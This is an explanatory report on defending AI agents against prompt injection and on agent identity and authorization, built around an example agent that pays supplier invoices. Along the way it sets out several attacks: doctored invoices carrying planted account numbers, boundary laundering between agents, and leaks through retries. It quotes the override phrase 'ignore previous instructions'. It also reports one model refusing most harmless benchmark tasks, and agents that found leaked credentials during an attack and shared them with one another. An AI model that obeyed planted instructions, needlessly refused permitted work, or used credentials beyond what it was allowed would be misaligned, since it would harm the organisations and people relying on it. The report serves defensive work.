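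These limits have to be built into the network and the tools, because stating them in the agent's instructions doesn't put them in place. Anthropic found that its models had internet access in exercises that their instructions described as offline.

Patching can remove known flaws in ordinary software, such as the program that opens PDF invoices. It is still necessary, because a criminal who can take over that program doesn't need to trick the model. But retraining a model to resist one attack gives no assurance that it will resist the same attack in different words.

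Nannini and colleagues argue that a standard implementing the EU AI Act's cybersecurity requirements would have to deal with an agent's privileges in the system's architecture, outside the model. That is sensible whatever the law requires, because a limit enforced by ordinary software behaves as predictably as a conventional payment program.

### Defences that depend on judgement

Input filters look for injected instructions and block or remove them. The simplest filters search for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C warns against relying on this method because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways. More advanced filters use a classifier, an AI model trained to recognise attacks, but it may also misjudge a text.

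Developers often test such filters against a fixed collection of attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with attacks that adapted to each one, and found that fixed collections often made the defences look much stronger than they were. The filter PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adaptive attacks succeeded. The paper also cites work in which attackers who knew everything about the model and its defence brought success rates back above 90% for many published defences. Designs that restrict what an agent can do resisted attacks better, although agents using some of these designs completed far fewer tasks.

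Attacks also succeeded much more often when the user's request left the choice of action to whatever the agent found in a document. A finance manager can reduce this risk by asking the agent to "pay the approved invoices", which leaves only details such as the amount to the documents, rather than to "deal with the emails from suppliers".

Filters are still worth having against crude attacks, and they cost little to run. But the company shouldn't give the agent a permission that would be safe only if the filter never failed.

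Anomaly detection compares an agent's behaviour with its normal pattern. A change of bank details followed minutes later by a large payment is an obvious warning sign. David C recommends logging tool calls and, where appropriate, all of the model's inputs and outputs. He expects attackers to need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may give early warning. However, some suppliers do change banks just before an invoice falls due, so the system cannot reliably distinguish fraudulent changes from legitimate ones. Detection also prevents a loss only if the company holds the payment while someone investigates the alert.

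Red-teaming means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. It can show that an attack works, but not that every attack will fail. The usual benchmark for prompt injection is *AgentDojo*, released in 2024, which has 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or using an online bank, and 629 security test cases.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo for groups of cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models that had no outside protection. GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's instruction in 36.1% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 24.6%. Newer models did so less often, with Claude Fable 5 at 1.5% and GPT-5.5 at zero.

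A low rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model resists attacks. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the benchmark with attacks, and refusing tasks also makes an agent harder to hijack. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had a rate of only 2.1%, but it completed just 28% of the harmless tasks and was probably too weak to carry out many of the attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's rate of zero as evidence of general robustness, because larger adaptive tests have found successful attacks on every frontier model they covered.

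A low success rate can also create a high risk over many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1.5% chance of success, a criminal who sent 100 doctored invoices would have about a 78% chance of being paid at least once.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta proposes a design rule for as long as nobody can reliably detect and refuse injections. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

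- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside.

The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta", a similar warning by the programmer Simon Willison. If a job requires all three properties, Meta wants a person to approve the agent's actions, or some other reliable check on them.

The supplier-payment agent has all three, since it reads strangers' invoices (A), has access to supplier records (B) and sends money (C). The company could give up A by letting the agent read only messages from known suppliers, but that fails if a criminal has broken into a supplier's mailbox. It could give up B and use the agent only to copy invoice details into a form. Or it could restrict C, so that the agent prepares payments and a person sends them.

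David C quotes a related rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under it, a model that processes information from someone has only that person's privileges from then on. After opening a stranger's email, the payment agent could only submit an invoice, because that is all the stranger could do.

Meta's rule addresses only the worst consequences of prompt injection. It excludes milder ones, such as a false statement in an answer, and also agents' mistakes, hallucinations and excessive privileges. An agent with only B and C never reads hostile text, but it can still copy the wrong account number or take a harmful shortcut to clear an overdue invoice. Meta also warns that a user may approve a request without reading it. The categories are also coarse, since a £20 payment and a £48,000 payment both fall under C.

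### How CaMeL enforces security outside the model

An agent saves much less work if a person has to approve every payment. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), an attempt to let an agent read hostile text and act on sensitive systems without constant approval. It combines Hardy's capabilities with Willison's idea of using two models, one that plans and one that reads.

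Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts in detail. In the supplier-payment agent, they would work like this:

1. The manager asks the agent to pay the packaging supplier's latest invoice. A planning model sees this request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails or invoices. It writes a short program that finds the invoice, extracts the amount, looks up the supplier's account and sends the money.
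2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When the invoice arrives, the interpreter stores it without showing it to the planning model.
3. The program asks a quarantined model to extract the amount. This model reads the invoice but has no tools and can only return a value in a specified form, such as a number.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value calculated from other values takes on their labels.
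5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that examines the tool, its inputs and their labels and then allows or refuses the call.

This closely resembles a parameterised query, because the program exists before the hostile text arrives and the text can only supply values. The resemblance is incomplete because an injection can still make the quarantined model return a false amount. The labels and policies are meant to catch false values before they do damage.

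Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample policy for payments, written in a formal notation:

AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted))

AG means "at every point on every possible path", and a tainted value is one that depends on an untrusted source. The policy therefore forbids the agent from ever sending money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. This makes the account number hidden in the invoice useless to the criminal, but it also stops the agent from paying an amount it read from an honest invoice. The company would have to take the amount from its own purchase order or have a person confirm it.

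*CaMeLoT* extends CaMeL by checking policies against the whole program before any tool runs, rather than call by call. If the last step of a plan would break a rule, the check catches this at the start, and the planning model can try to repair the plan. The extension can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring someone to confirm a change of bank details before the next payment to that supplier. Because the check covers every path the program might take, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

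### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, against 84% for an agent without protection. Other researchers have since measured larger drops in task completion. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which compares CaMeL with a rival system, none of the 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks. The adaptation may partly explain this result.

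*MetaPermit* (2026) shows why the attack rate means little by itself. In its tests with the model MiniMax-M2.7, CaMeL blocked nearly all attacks, but mostly in runs where the agent also failed to do the user's task. Of 5,581 such runs, 4,706 contained at most two tool calls. An agent that stops that early has little opportunity to do anything harmful or useful. CaMeL also adds cost and delay by making the models process more text. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task needed about 2.8 times the usual input and 2.7 times the usual output.

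The most relevant comparison for a payment agent is in *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). They used AgentDojo's banking tasks to compare their own agent, Randori, to CaMeL with and without its policies. Each of the 16 tasks ran three times.

| Agent | Model | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks in completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
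| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

With only 16 different tasks, small differences between the rows mean little, but the policies clearly reduce the number of tasks CaMeL completes by almost half. Few attacks succeed even without the policies, so their measured benefit is small. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs a tool call that an honest plan would never include. Separating the planning model from hostile text is usually enough to defeat those attacks. In the other 47 combinations, the honest plan might already contain everything the attacker needs. Paying suppliers belongs with those 47, because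 every honest plan already includes a payment, so a company would be unwise to switch off the policies for that job.

A vague request can undo the separation, as it did in one failure without policies. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for each available tool, so the program could do whatever the file required. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose which tools to use.

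### CaMeL's successors

Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's labelling. If a policy blocks a program, CaMeL tries again, and its interpreter doesn't track what the failed attempt revealed. A blocked attempt might show that an account balance is above £10,000. An attacker could work out the exact balance by repeating such attempts with different thresholds. Randori keeps its retries inside the part of the system that tracks labels, and Garby and colleagues have a machine-checked proof that this tracking works. A program can still declare an untrusted value trustworthy, but only in an explicit step that an auditor can find.

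Other successors deal with agents that work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the details to an outside address. The coordinating agent never passed this text to its own planning model. But it put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the outside email to its plan.

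The researchers call this boundary laundering. They prove that, under mild assumptions, protecting each agent separately cannot secure a whole system of this kind if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, works like a parameterised query between two agents: it splits each request into an instruction and a set of values, and the interpreter refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

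In tests on five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by less than one further point for those two models. The loss may therefore shrink as models get better at planning, but all these tests ran without policies, which caused most of the loss in the banking tests.

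Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect, because they normally choose each click after seeing the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write a much longer program with branches for situations that might arise, such as a cookie notice. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. Hostile content could no longer add steps, but a fake button could still lead the agent down a branch that suited the attacker. Policies offer little help, since a click may close a window or confirm a payment. A company that wants to enforce policies on payments should therefore give its agent a payment tool with named inputs instead of the bank's website.

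### A false invoice without an instruction

CaMeL assumes the user's request is honest. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust in the initial prompt as one of the gaps companies would have to close. If an accounts clerk entered his own bank account as the packaging supplier's, CaMeL would produce a plan that pays him and label the account number as trusted. CaMeL also would not stop a thief who uses the agent's stolen token to contact the bank directly, because those requests never pass through the interpreter.

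Even with honest staff and a safe token, text can mislead an agent without resembling an injection. An invoice is already a request for payment, so a false one needs no hidden instruction. A criminal can copy the packaging supplier's letterhead, bill for boxes that nobody ordered and print his own account number. A filter that looks for attacks on AI systems would not flag this invoice, because it contains no injection.

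In both successful attacks on Randori, the task was to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request. Garby and colleagues think defences that track where information comes from cannot stop such attacks. When they removed Randori's ability to declare file contents trustworthy, the attack failed, but so did legitimate tasks that required a payment based on a file. CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the threats they meant to address.

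Policies stop some false invoices. If the account number has to come from the company's own records, a criminal who copies a supplier's letterhead can't redirect the payment, and if the amount has to match a purchase order, a supplier can't add to the bill. But a label records where a value came from, not whether it is true, so a criminal's account number that was entered in the supplier records last month now comes from a trusted source. Labels also don't stop an invoice for goods that never arrived, since its account number and amount can both match the company's records.

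## How can a system tell which agent is acting, and for whom?

A thief who has the supplier-payment agent's token can send requests straight to the supplier database, bypassing every defence built around the model. The database can identify the requester only by the credential, whether the request comes from the thief or the agent. What the company can find out afterwards therefore depends on whose credential the agent carries.

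### Borrowed passwords and shared keys

The quickest way to get an agent working is to give it the finance manager's own username and password. This has become a common pattern among both employees and consumers, according to NIST's August 2026 post on agent identity. After the £48,000 payment, the database log might contain this entry:

`Thursday 09:14 | user: finance-manager | changed bank details | packaging supplier`

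The log entry would look the same whether the manager made the change, the agent made it for her, or a thief used her password. If she denies making the change, nobody can prove her wrong. The log lacks non-repudiation, the security term for evidence good enough that whoever took an action can't credibly deny it. The company also can't lock the agent out without changing her password, which locks her out too.

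With a shared API key, the log records the key instead of a person. If the agent shares its key with a reporting script and a colleague's test agent, any of the three could have made the change, and the log entry doesn't show who asked for it.

Agents installed on a laptop cause the same trouble in a less obvious way. They often run under the employee's account, so every command looks like hers, and the company struggles to keep a central list of the agents. NIST also warns about elicitation, a feature that lets an agent ask its user for more information during a task. An agent could use it to ask for a password. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a warning against using elicitation for sensitive information.

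People often share passwords because the system gives them no better way to pass on access. In an example from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which promotes identity systems without a central provider, Alice lets Bob read a file by adding him to its access list. Bob wants Carol to read it too, but only Alice can add her. If Alice is away, Bob can wait or, more probably, give Carol his login.

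### Impersonation and delegation

An agent that uses the manager's password is impersonating her, even though she agreed to it. Under delegation, the log entry would name both the agent that made the change and the manager it acted for. Office workers have long made the same distinction when signing letters. An assistant who signs "p.p." shows that she is signing for her manager, while one who copies the manager's signature hides her own part, even with permission.

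Delegation requires the agent to have its own identity. The simplest kind is a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. If an administrator creates one called supplier-payment-agent, the agent's actions can be logged separately from the manager's. But the agent usually logs in with a long-lived password or key that someone could copy, and the log doesn't show who gave the agent its instructions.

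Workload certificates remove the stored password. In a concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone (SPIFFE) and its software, SPIRE, as one way to identify agents. For the supplier-payment agent, it would work like this:

1. An administrator registers a name for the agent and the conditions a program must meet to use it, such as running on a particular server from an approved software package.
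2. When the agent starts, it asks SPIRE for a certificate. SPIRE checks with the operating system or cloud platform which program is asking, and compares the answer with the conditions. Engineers call this attestation.
3. If everything matches, the agent receives a certificate that links its name to a cryptographic key. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and SPIRE renews it automatically.
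4. The agent proves to other services that it holds the key, without revealing it.

The certificate identifies the agent but not the manager. OAuth, the standard behind screens where you let an app see your calendar, links the agent's access to her. The company registers the agent as a client of its authorization server, which issues tokens. The manager logs in there and approves the agent's access, and the agent receives a token without receiving her password. The token may also identify the client. However, a platform that runs fifty agents may have registered only once, and then the token identifies the platform rather than the agent.

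### A token with two names

Token exchange puts the manager and the agent in one token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, published it in 2020 as RFC 8693. The agent sends the authorization server a token that represents the manager and another that represents itself, and names the service it wants to use. The server checks both tokens and whether this agent may act for this manager. It then issues a new token, which in simplified form might contain these fields:

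| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss (issuer) | company-login-server | The server that issued and signed the token |
| sub (subject) | finance-manager | The person the agent acts for |
| act (actor) | supplier-payment-agent | The agent making the request |
| aud (audience) | payment-service | The service that may accept the token |
| scope | create-payment | The kind of action it allows |
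| exp (expiry) | Thursday 09:10 | When it stops working |
| cnf (confirmation) | Fingerprint of the agent's key | The key that the sender must prove it holds |
| jti (token ID) | 7f3a | A unique number for finding the token in logs |

The server signs these fields, so the agent can't change the manager's name without invalidating the signature. The payment service checks the signature, audience and expiry time, and logs both names.

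RFC 8693 also allows impersonation. If the server leaves out the act field, the new token names only the manager, and the log is no better than it was with her password. A company that buys a product supporting token exchange should check whether an actual token identifies the agent.

The Thursday timer causes another problem, because the manager may have set it in March and be on holiday when it starts the agent. The company can store a long-lived permission from her, which it then has to protect, and cancel when she leaves the company. Or it can let the agent act for the company under the agent's own name. The token then doesn't identify a person, so the company needs a separate record of who is responsible for the agent.

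### Three agents in a chain

Suppose the company splits up the work. The supplier-payment agent passes changes of bank details to a records agent, which asks a verification agent to check the new account and save it in the supplier database. If each agent exchanges its token before the next call, the last token contains the whole chain:

```
sub: finance-manager
act: verification-agent
     act: records-agent
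          act: supplier-payment-agent
```

The outermost actor is the agent making the current request, and the earlier agents are nested inside it. Under RFC 8693, the database should base its decision only on the manager and the current actor. The earlier agents are listed for information only, so an auditor can use them, but the database can't refuse a request because one of them is doubtful.

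The chain is complete only if every agent does its exchange. Developers often take shortcuts, and the database log then loses part of it:

| How the last call happens | Names in the database log | Names missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent exchanges its token | Manager and all three agents | None |
| The verification agent uses its own service account | Verification agent | Manager and the two earlier agents |
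| The agents forward the first token unchanged | Manager and supplier-payment agent | The records agent and the verification agent |
| The verification agent belongs to another company and uses that company's token | The other company or its agent | Manager and the two earlier agents |

*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post by the access-control company Permit.io, describes the service-account problem, in which the last service in a chain of calls often receives only the calling agent's credential, without information about what the user originally wanted or the limits she set. The Coalition for Secure AI's *After RSAC 2026 the MCP security question everyone kept asking* (2026) adds that every link in such a chain is a potential confused deputy because it makes decisions on behalf of the original caller.

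Even with only one agent, the token format can be inadequate if the agent works for several people. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for multiple principals within a single task. If three managers have each approved some of this week's invoices, a token with one name in its sub field attributes some invoices to the wrong person. The agent would need a separate token for each manager's invoices.

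### Drafts that would repair the chain

Several IETF drafts aim to keep the principal's name attached, and NIST's August post lists three of them among the emerging standards for agents.

Transaction Tokens are for chains inside one organisation. When the manager's request enters the company's systems, a central service issues a short-lived signed record of who made it and what it was for. Each later service passes this record on and identifies itself with its own credential. The verification agent could then keep its service account, and the log would still identify the manager. *Transaction Tokens For Agents*, a separate proposal from 2025, would add distinct fields for the agent and its principal.

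Under Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), every program gets its own credential and uses its key to prove that it sent a call. If the verification agent forwarded a token meant for the supplier-payment agent, the database could detect that the token didn't match the sender.

The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant handles requests from one application to another. (A JWT, or JSON Web Token, is the usual format for the fields in the table above.) The company's login server signs a statement that a certain user is working through a certain client, and the other application's server accepts the statement and issues its own token. Both applications must trust the same login server, so the method suits cloud services the company rents but not an agent from a supplier the company has never dealt with.

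All of these drafts require every service in the chain to take part. One old accounting program that accepts only a service account would break the link again. WorkOS, which sells login software to businesses, tells companies with deep agent chains to "expect to pioneer".

### What belongs to an agent's identity

The actor's name in the token is "supplier-payment-agent", but the company could keep that name and change almost everything else about the agent, including its model, instructions and tools. Booth and colleagues asked the public which details an agent's identity needs, whether those details should be fixed or depend on the task, and whether to tie an identity to particular hardware or software.

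A SPIFFE certificate identifies a running process, and attestation can confirm that the process started from approved software. But the process often sends text to a model running on its developer's servers, and the certificate remains valid if the developer updates the model. The agent's instructions may also be in a settings file that attestation doesn't check, and a tool's supplier can change what the tool does.

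The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, calls it "identity drift" when an agent's abilities change but its trust level and permissions stay the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. The supplier-payment agent might have begun as a tool for copying invoice details into a form. If someone later connected it to the bank, it would still have the name and security approval of the harmless version.

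It seems more practical to give an agent a stable name and record its model version, instructions and list of tools for each run than to build those details into its identity. If they were part of the identity, every change would create a new one, and even correcting a typo in the instructions would require new approval from every service. With a record of each run, an investigator could still see that the £48,000 left two days after someone edited the instructions.

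Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* distinguishes an agent run, which ends when its task is done, from a long-lived agent service that handles many tasks. The supplier-payment agent is a service, and each Thursday's work is a run. If every run has its own identifier, the company can cancel a suspicious run without stopping the others.

### A valid credential and a hijacked agent

Authentication establishes that the sender of a request holds the right key. A doctored invoice can trick an agent without affecting anything authentication checks, because it changes only the text in the model's input. The agent is still running approved software on the right server with a current certificate, and the manager did ask it to pay the invoices.

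*Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (Biometric Update, 2026) reports that Dominic Forrest raised the same problem with passkeys, a cryptographic replacement for passwords, at an industry conference. Forrest is chief technology officer of iProov, which sells biometric identity checks.

Logging the names of both the principal and the agent would still have narrowed the search after the £48,000 payment. If the dishonest clerk gave his instruction while logged in as himself, the sub field would contain his name instead of the manager's. The doctored invoice, the misread attachment and the shortcut would all leave the same entry, with the manager as principal and the agent as actor.

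The cnf field helps protect against token theft. It is part of Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), an OAuth extension under which the agent signs a small proof with its private key for every request. The service rejects the token if the proof is missing or signed with another key, so a thief who copies the token from a log file can't use it. A thief who controls the agent's server may still be able to use the key there.

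These names are most useful in a log that the agent can't edit. The Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar recommends relying on the log kept by the system that receives the request, here the supplier database or the bank, and treating the agent's own summary as an unverified claim.

### Registration, ownership and retirement

When an accounts clerk joins a company, the personnel department creates a file for her, and when she leaves, it tells the IT department to close her accounts. But an agent may start when a developer pastes a key into a settings file, and nobody has to report that it has finished. Kantara points out that agents can be created without any standard process for issuing credentials, can exist for seconds or indefinitely, and are easy to copy.

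A company can keep track of its agents in a register. The TechRadar article recommends recording each agent's owner, its access and the model it runs on. The owner has to be a person who is accountable for the agent, and attestation software cannot determine who that is. The company also has to name a new owner when the old one changes jobs. Otherwise, an investigator who looks up the supplier-payment agent may find the name of someone who left a year ago.

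Booth and colleagues list the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), a standard that could connect such a register to the systems an agent uses. SCIM lets one system create, update and remove accounts in others. Companies already use it for employees, and a single entry in the register could likewise open or close an agent's accounts with the bank, the email service and the supplier database.

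People easily forget to close an agent's account when they retire the agent. Suppose the company tested a trial version of the payment agent on last year's invoices, then launched the real one and left the trial account open. Kantara calls such accounts orphaned identities and warns that criminals can exploit their dormant credentials. Other agents can exploit them too. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents found working credentials and shared access information with one another.

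Short-lived credentials expire soon after a program stops, but if the trial agent is still running on a forgotten server, SPIRE will keep renewing its certificate. Someone has to stop the agent, delete its registration and cancel any keys and stored permissions. The company should keep the old name in its records and never give it to another agent, or an auditor may confuse the two.

Few companies seem to do all this. Help Net Security's *In 2027, "the agent did it" stops being an excuse* (2026) reports research by SailPoint, which sells identity controls for agents. In that research, 79% of enterprises had agents in production, but only 2% had identity controls designed for them. The result depends heavily on the question, since the same research found that 24% of enterprises govern the security of their agents. SailPoint also counts 45 machine identities for every human one and says that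 agents hold 22% of non-human accounts. If both figures cover the same accounts, there are about ten agent accounts per person, too many to track from memory.

### NIST's project

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth and colleagues for comment. The paper proposed demonstrating how existing identity standards could work for agents inside companies, and excluded agents from untrusted outside sources. Many of its questions were basic, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent and how to link an agent's actions to a person's approval.

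Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told the conference that Biometric Update covered that NIST had received about 650 responses by email, most with dozens of pages of attachments. He said NIST normally starts this kind of work when standards are much more mature. NIST decided early on to include consumers' agents as well as companies' own.

The August post drew on these responses to describe existing bad habits. These include shared passwords, agents running on local user accounts, long-lived keys, overly broad access, and approval requests so frequent that people stop reading them. NIST says that identity specialists have fought most of these habits for decades and that agents make the consequences worse. It adds that connecting an agent securely must also be easy for consumers, or they will keep sharing passwords.

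The NCCoE then released a summary of the comments, and it now takes feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" is the agencies' new term for AI.)

On 27 October 2026, Harold Booth and three co-authors published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises them. Every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes are higher. The tenets also separate what an agent is allowed to do from what it decides to try, and require a record of actions that the agent can't alter.

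NIST intends companies to combine the tenets. To stop a confused deputy, for example, a company needs delegation, least privilege, a policy kept separate from the agent, and access decisions that are always the same for the same request. A token that names both the agent and whoever it acts for would supply only the delegation.

NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The company using the supplier-payment agent could already give it a separate identity and short-lived tokens, because SPIFFE and OAuth support both. Tracing a request through several agents and organisations is harder, because much of the work on this is still in draft. NIST plans to build examples with commercial products and publish a practice guide, but until then companies have no official model to copy.

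### Extend the old standards or build new ones?

Galluzzo says the people who advised NIST disagree about whether agents need an evolution of existing standards or a revolution, but more of them favour evolution. NIST also favours evolution in its August post. Many companies already use OAuth and SPIFFE, engineers know the weaknesses of both, and MCP relies on OAuth for authorization. A company that starts with these standards can protect its payment agent this year.

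*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, by South, is the most detailed survey of the question. The OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online login, published it in October 2025. South finds that existing frameworks can handle simple cases, such as an agent working within one organisation. He leaves open harder questions about highly autonomous agents, including how to delegate authority to them and whether they need identities designed specially for agents. WorkOS, which sells software based on the existing standards, supported the paper by contributing some of South's time.

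Even those standards may not be widely available in practice. In its answer to a separate NIST enquiry, the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes a gap between the detailed access decisions that users and agents expect and what companies have installed. New standards would take even longer to reach the old accounting program.

The case for new foundations is strongest where agents from different organisations interact. Suppose the packaging supplier's agent contacts the company about an overdue invoice. With OAuth, the company would normally have to register that agent in advance or trust the supplier's login server. A commenter on NIST's post, from the company Hushmesh, argued that anyone who trusts such an agent also has to trust the operators, key storage and infrastructure behind it, and that these dependencies increase as more organisations join the chain.

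Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are one proposed answer. A DID is a name that its holder controls with a cryptographic key, without an account at a central provider, and others can look up the matching public key. The packaging firm could sign a statement, called a verifiable credential, that a certain agent represents it on billing. The company would check the signature with the firm's public key, even if it had never dealt with that agent.

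In a comment, astral100 (2026) asked NIST to add decentralized identifiers (DIDs) to the project, while accepting that the enterprise standards meet a real need. SpruceID, which sells credential software, wants NIST to test OAuth delegation against credentials that carry their own permissions, and to compare their security, running costs and ability to scale. Such a test would be more useful than further argument, because the two approaches can work together. A company could keep OAuth for its own systems and accept verifiable credentials from outside.

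A DID doesn't prove who its holder is or that the holder is honest. A criminal can create one in minutes, call himself the packaging supplier and sign every message correctly. The company would still have to confirm that the identifier belongs to its supplier through a channel it already trusts, such as a phone number from an old contract. It should check the same way before accepting a new bank account for the supplier.

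## How much authority should an agent hold, and for how long?

A service that has identified an agent and its principal still has to decide what the agent may do. Most companies make such decisions with role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to a role instead of a person. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes this method as widely used in finance and healthcare. A new accounts clerk, for example, gets the accounts-payable role, so nobody has to work out what she will need each day.

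A role grants access to everything a job might involve. The supplier-payment agent normally only has to read approved invoices and create payments, but the accounts-payable role would also let it edit supplier records, export the ledger and read old contracts. The clerk has the same access, but she works at human speed, and an instruction in an invoice to export the ledger would puzzle her. A hijacked agent could use every permission in the role within minutes.

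Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies accepted broad roles for people because setting permissions for each task was impractical. An agent's tasks, however, arrive as text that software can read, so setting permissions for each task may now be practical. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, which suggests that much of the access now granted could be removed.

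### Actions nobody can list in advance

Least privilege requires someone to know which actions a task needs. For a conventional payment program, a developer can list them from the code. A company uses an agent partly because it can't write such a list. If an invoice lacks an order number, the agent has to search old emails. If the goods came in two deliveries, it needs the warehouse system.

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coding assistant on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The user asks for a summary of one project's open issues, which requires two read-only tools. A common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and lets it use them in every project the user can reach. In a reported attack, text planted in a public project led an agent to publish its user's private projects. A read-only token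 for a single project would have prevented this. But the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing program, which requires permission to change code, and the request after that may concern another project.

### Tools for narrower permissions

The usual way to limit an OAuth token is with a scope, such as `create-payment`, which typically describes a kind of action but not the payee or amount. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) contrasts permission to "transfer" with permission to "transfer $100 to Bob", which is what the user's task implies.

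Rich Authorization Requests add that detail. The agent asks for a structured permission, and the authorization server can put it in the token. In simplified form:

```
type: supplier-payment
action: create
payee: packaging-supplier
maximum: £5,000
```

The payment service still has to check these fields, and someone has to know the payee and amount when the agent requests the token.

Other tools limit how long a token works and who can use it. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes, but members of its working group have seen companies store tokens that last four months. Just-in-time access gives an agent a permission when a task needs it and removes it when the task ends. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) uses the term "zero standing privilege" for an agent that holds no access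 between tasks. DPoP ties a token to the agent's private key, so a thief can't use a copied token. None of these measures stops an agent that is hijacked mid-task, because it has the key and can obtain new tokens.

NIST describes Transaction Tokens, signed records that follow a request from service to service, as a way to ensure that authority shrinks as agents and services pass it along.

A company can also move the decision from the agent to a policy engine, a separate program that allows or refuses each request based on its details. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, criticises common software kits for building agents for treating access to a tool as permission to use it by default. In a sample rule from the Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), an invoice agent may create a payment if it acts for an accounts-payable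 analyst, the amount is no more than 5,000, the supplier is on an approved list and a risk score is below 70.

| Tool | Status | What a hijacked payment agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth scopes | Finished standard, in wide use | Pay anyone any amount, if it has `create-payment` |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Finished standard (RFC 9396), supported by some login products | Pay a false invoice that fits the payee and maximum |
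| Short-lived tokens | Part of OAuth, in wide use alongside very long-lived ones | Renew its token and carry on |
| DPoP | Finished standard (RFC 9449), supported by some login products | Sign its requests with its own key |
| Transaction Tokens | IETF draft | Anything the original request allowed |
| Outside policy decisions | Policy engines are in wide use; the OpenID Foundation has a specification, AuthZEN, for connecting to them | Anything the rules fail to forbid |

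Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured how much it helps to narrow an agent's permissions once hostile text has misled its model. The experiment tested five small models in 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Each time a model chose an action after reading the hostile text, the software replayed the same request under four kinds of access. Of the 2,054 requests that fell outside the models' task, 1,649 went through with a broad token and none with a token limited to the task, which also didn't block any legitimate requests.

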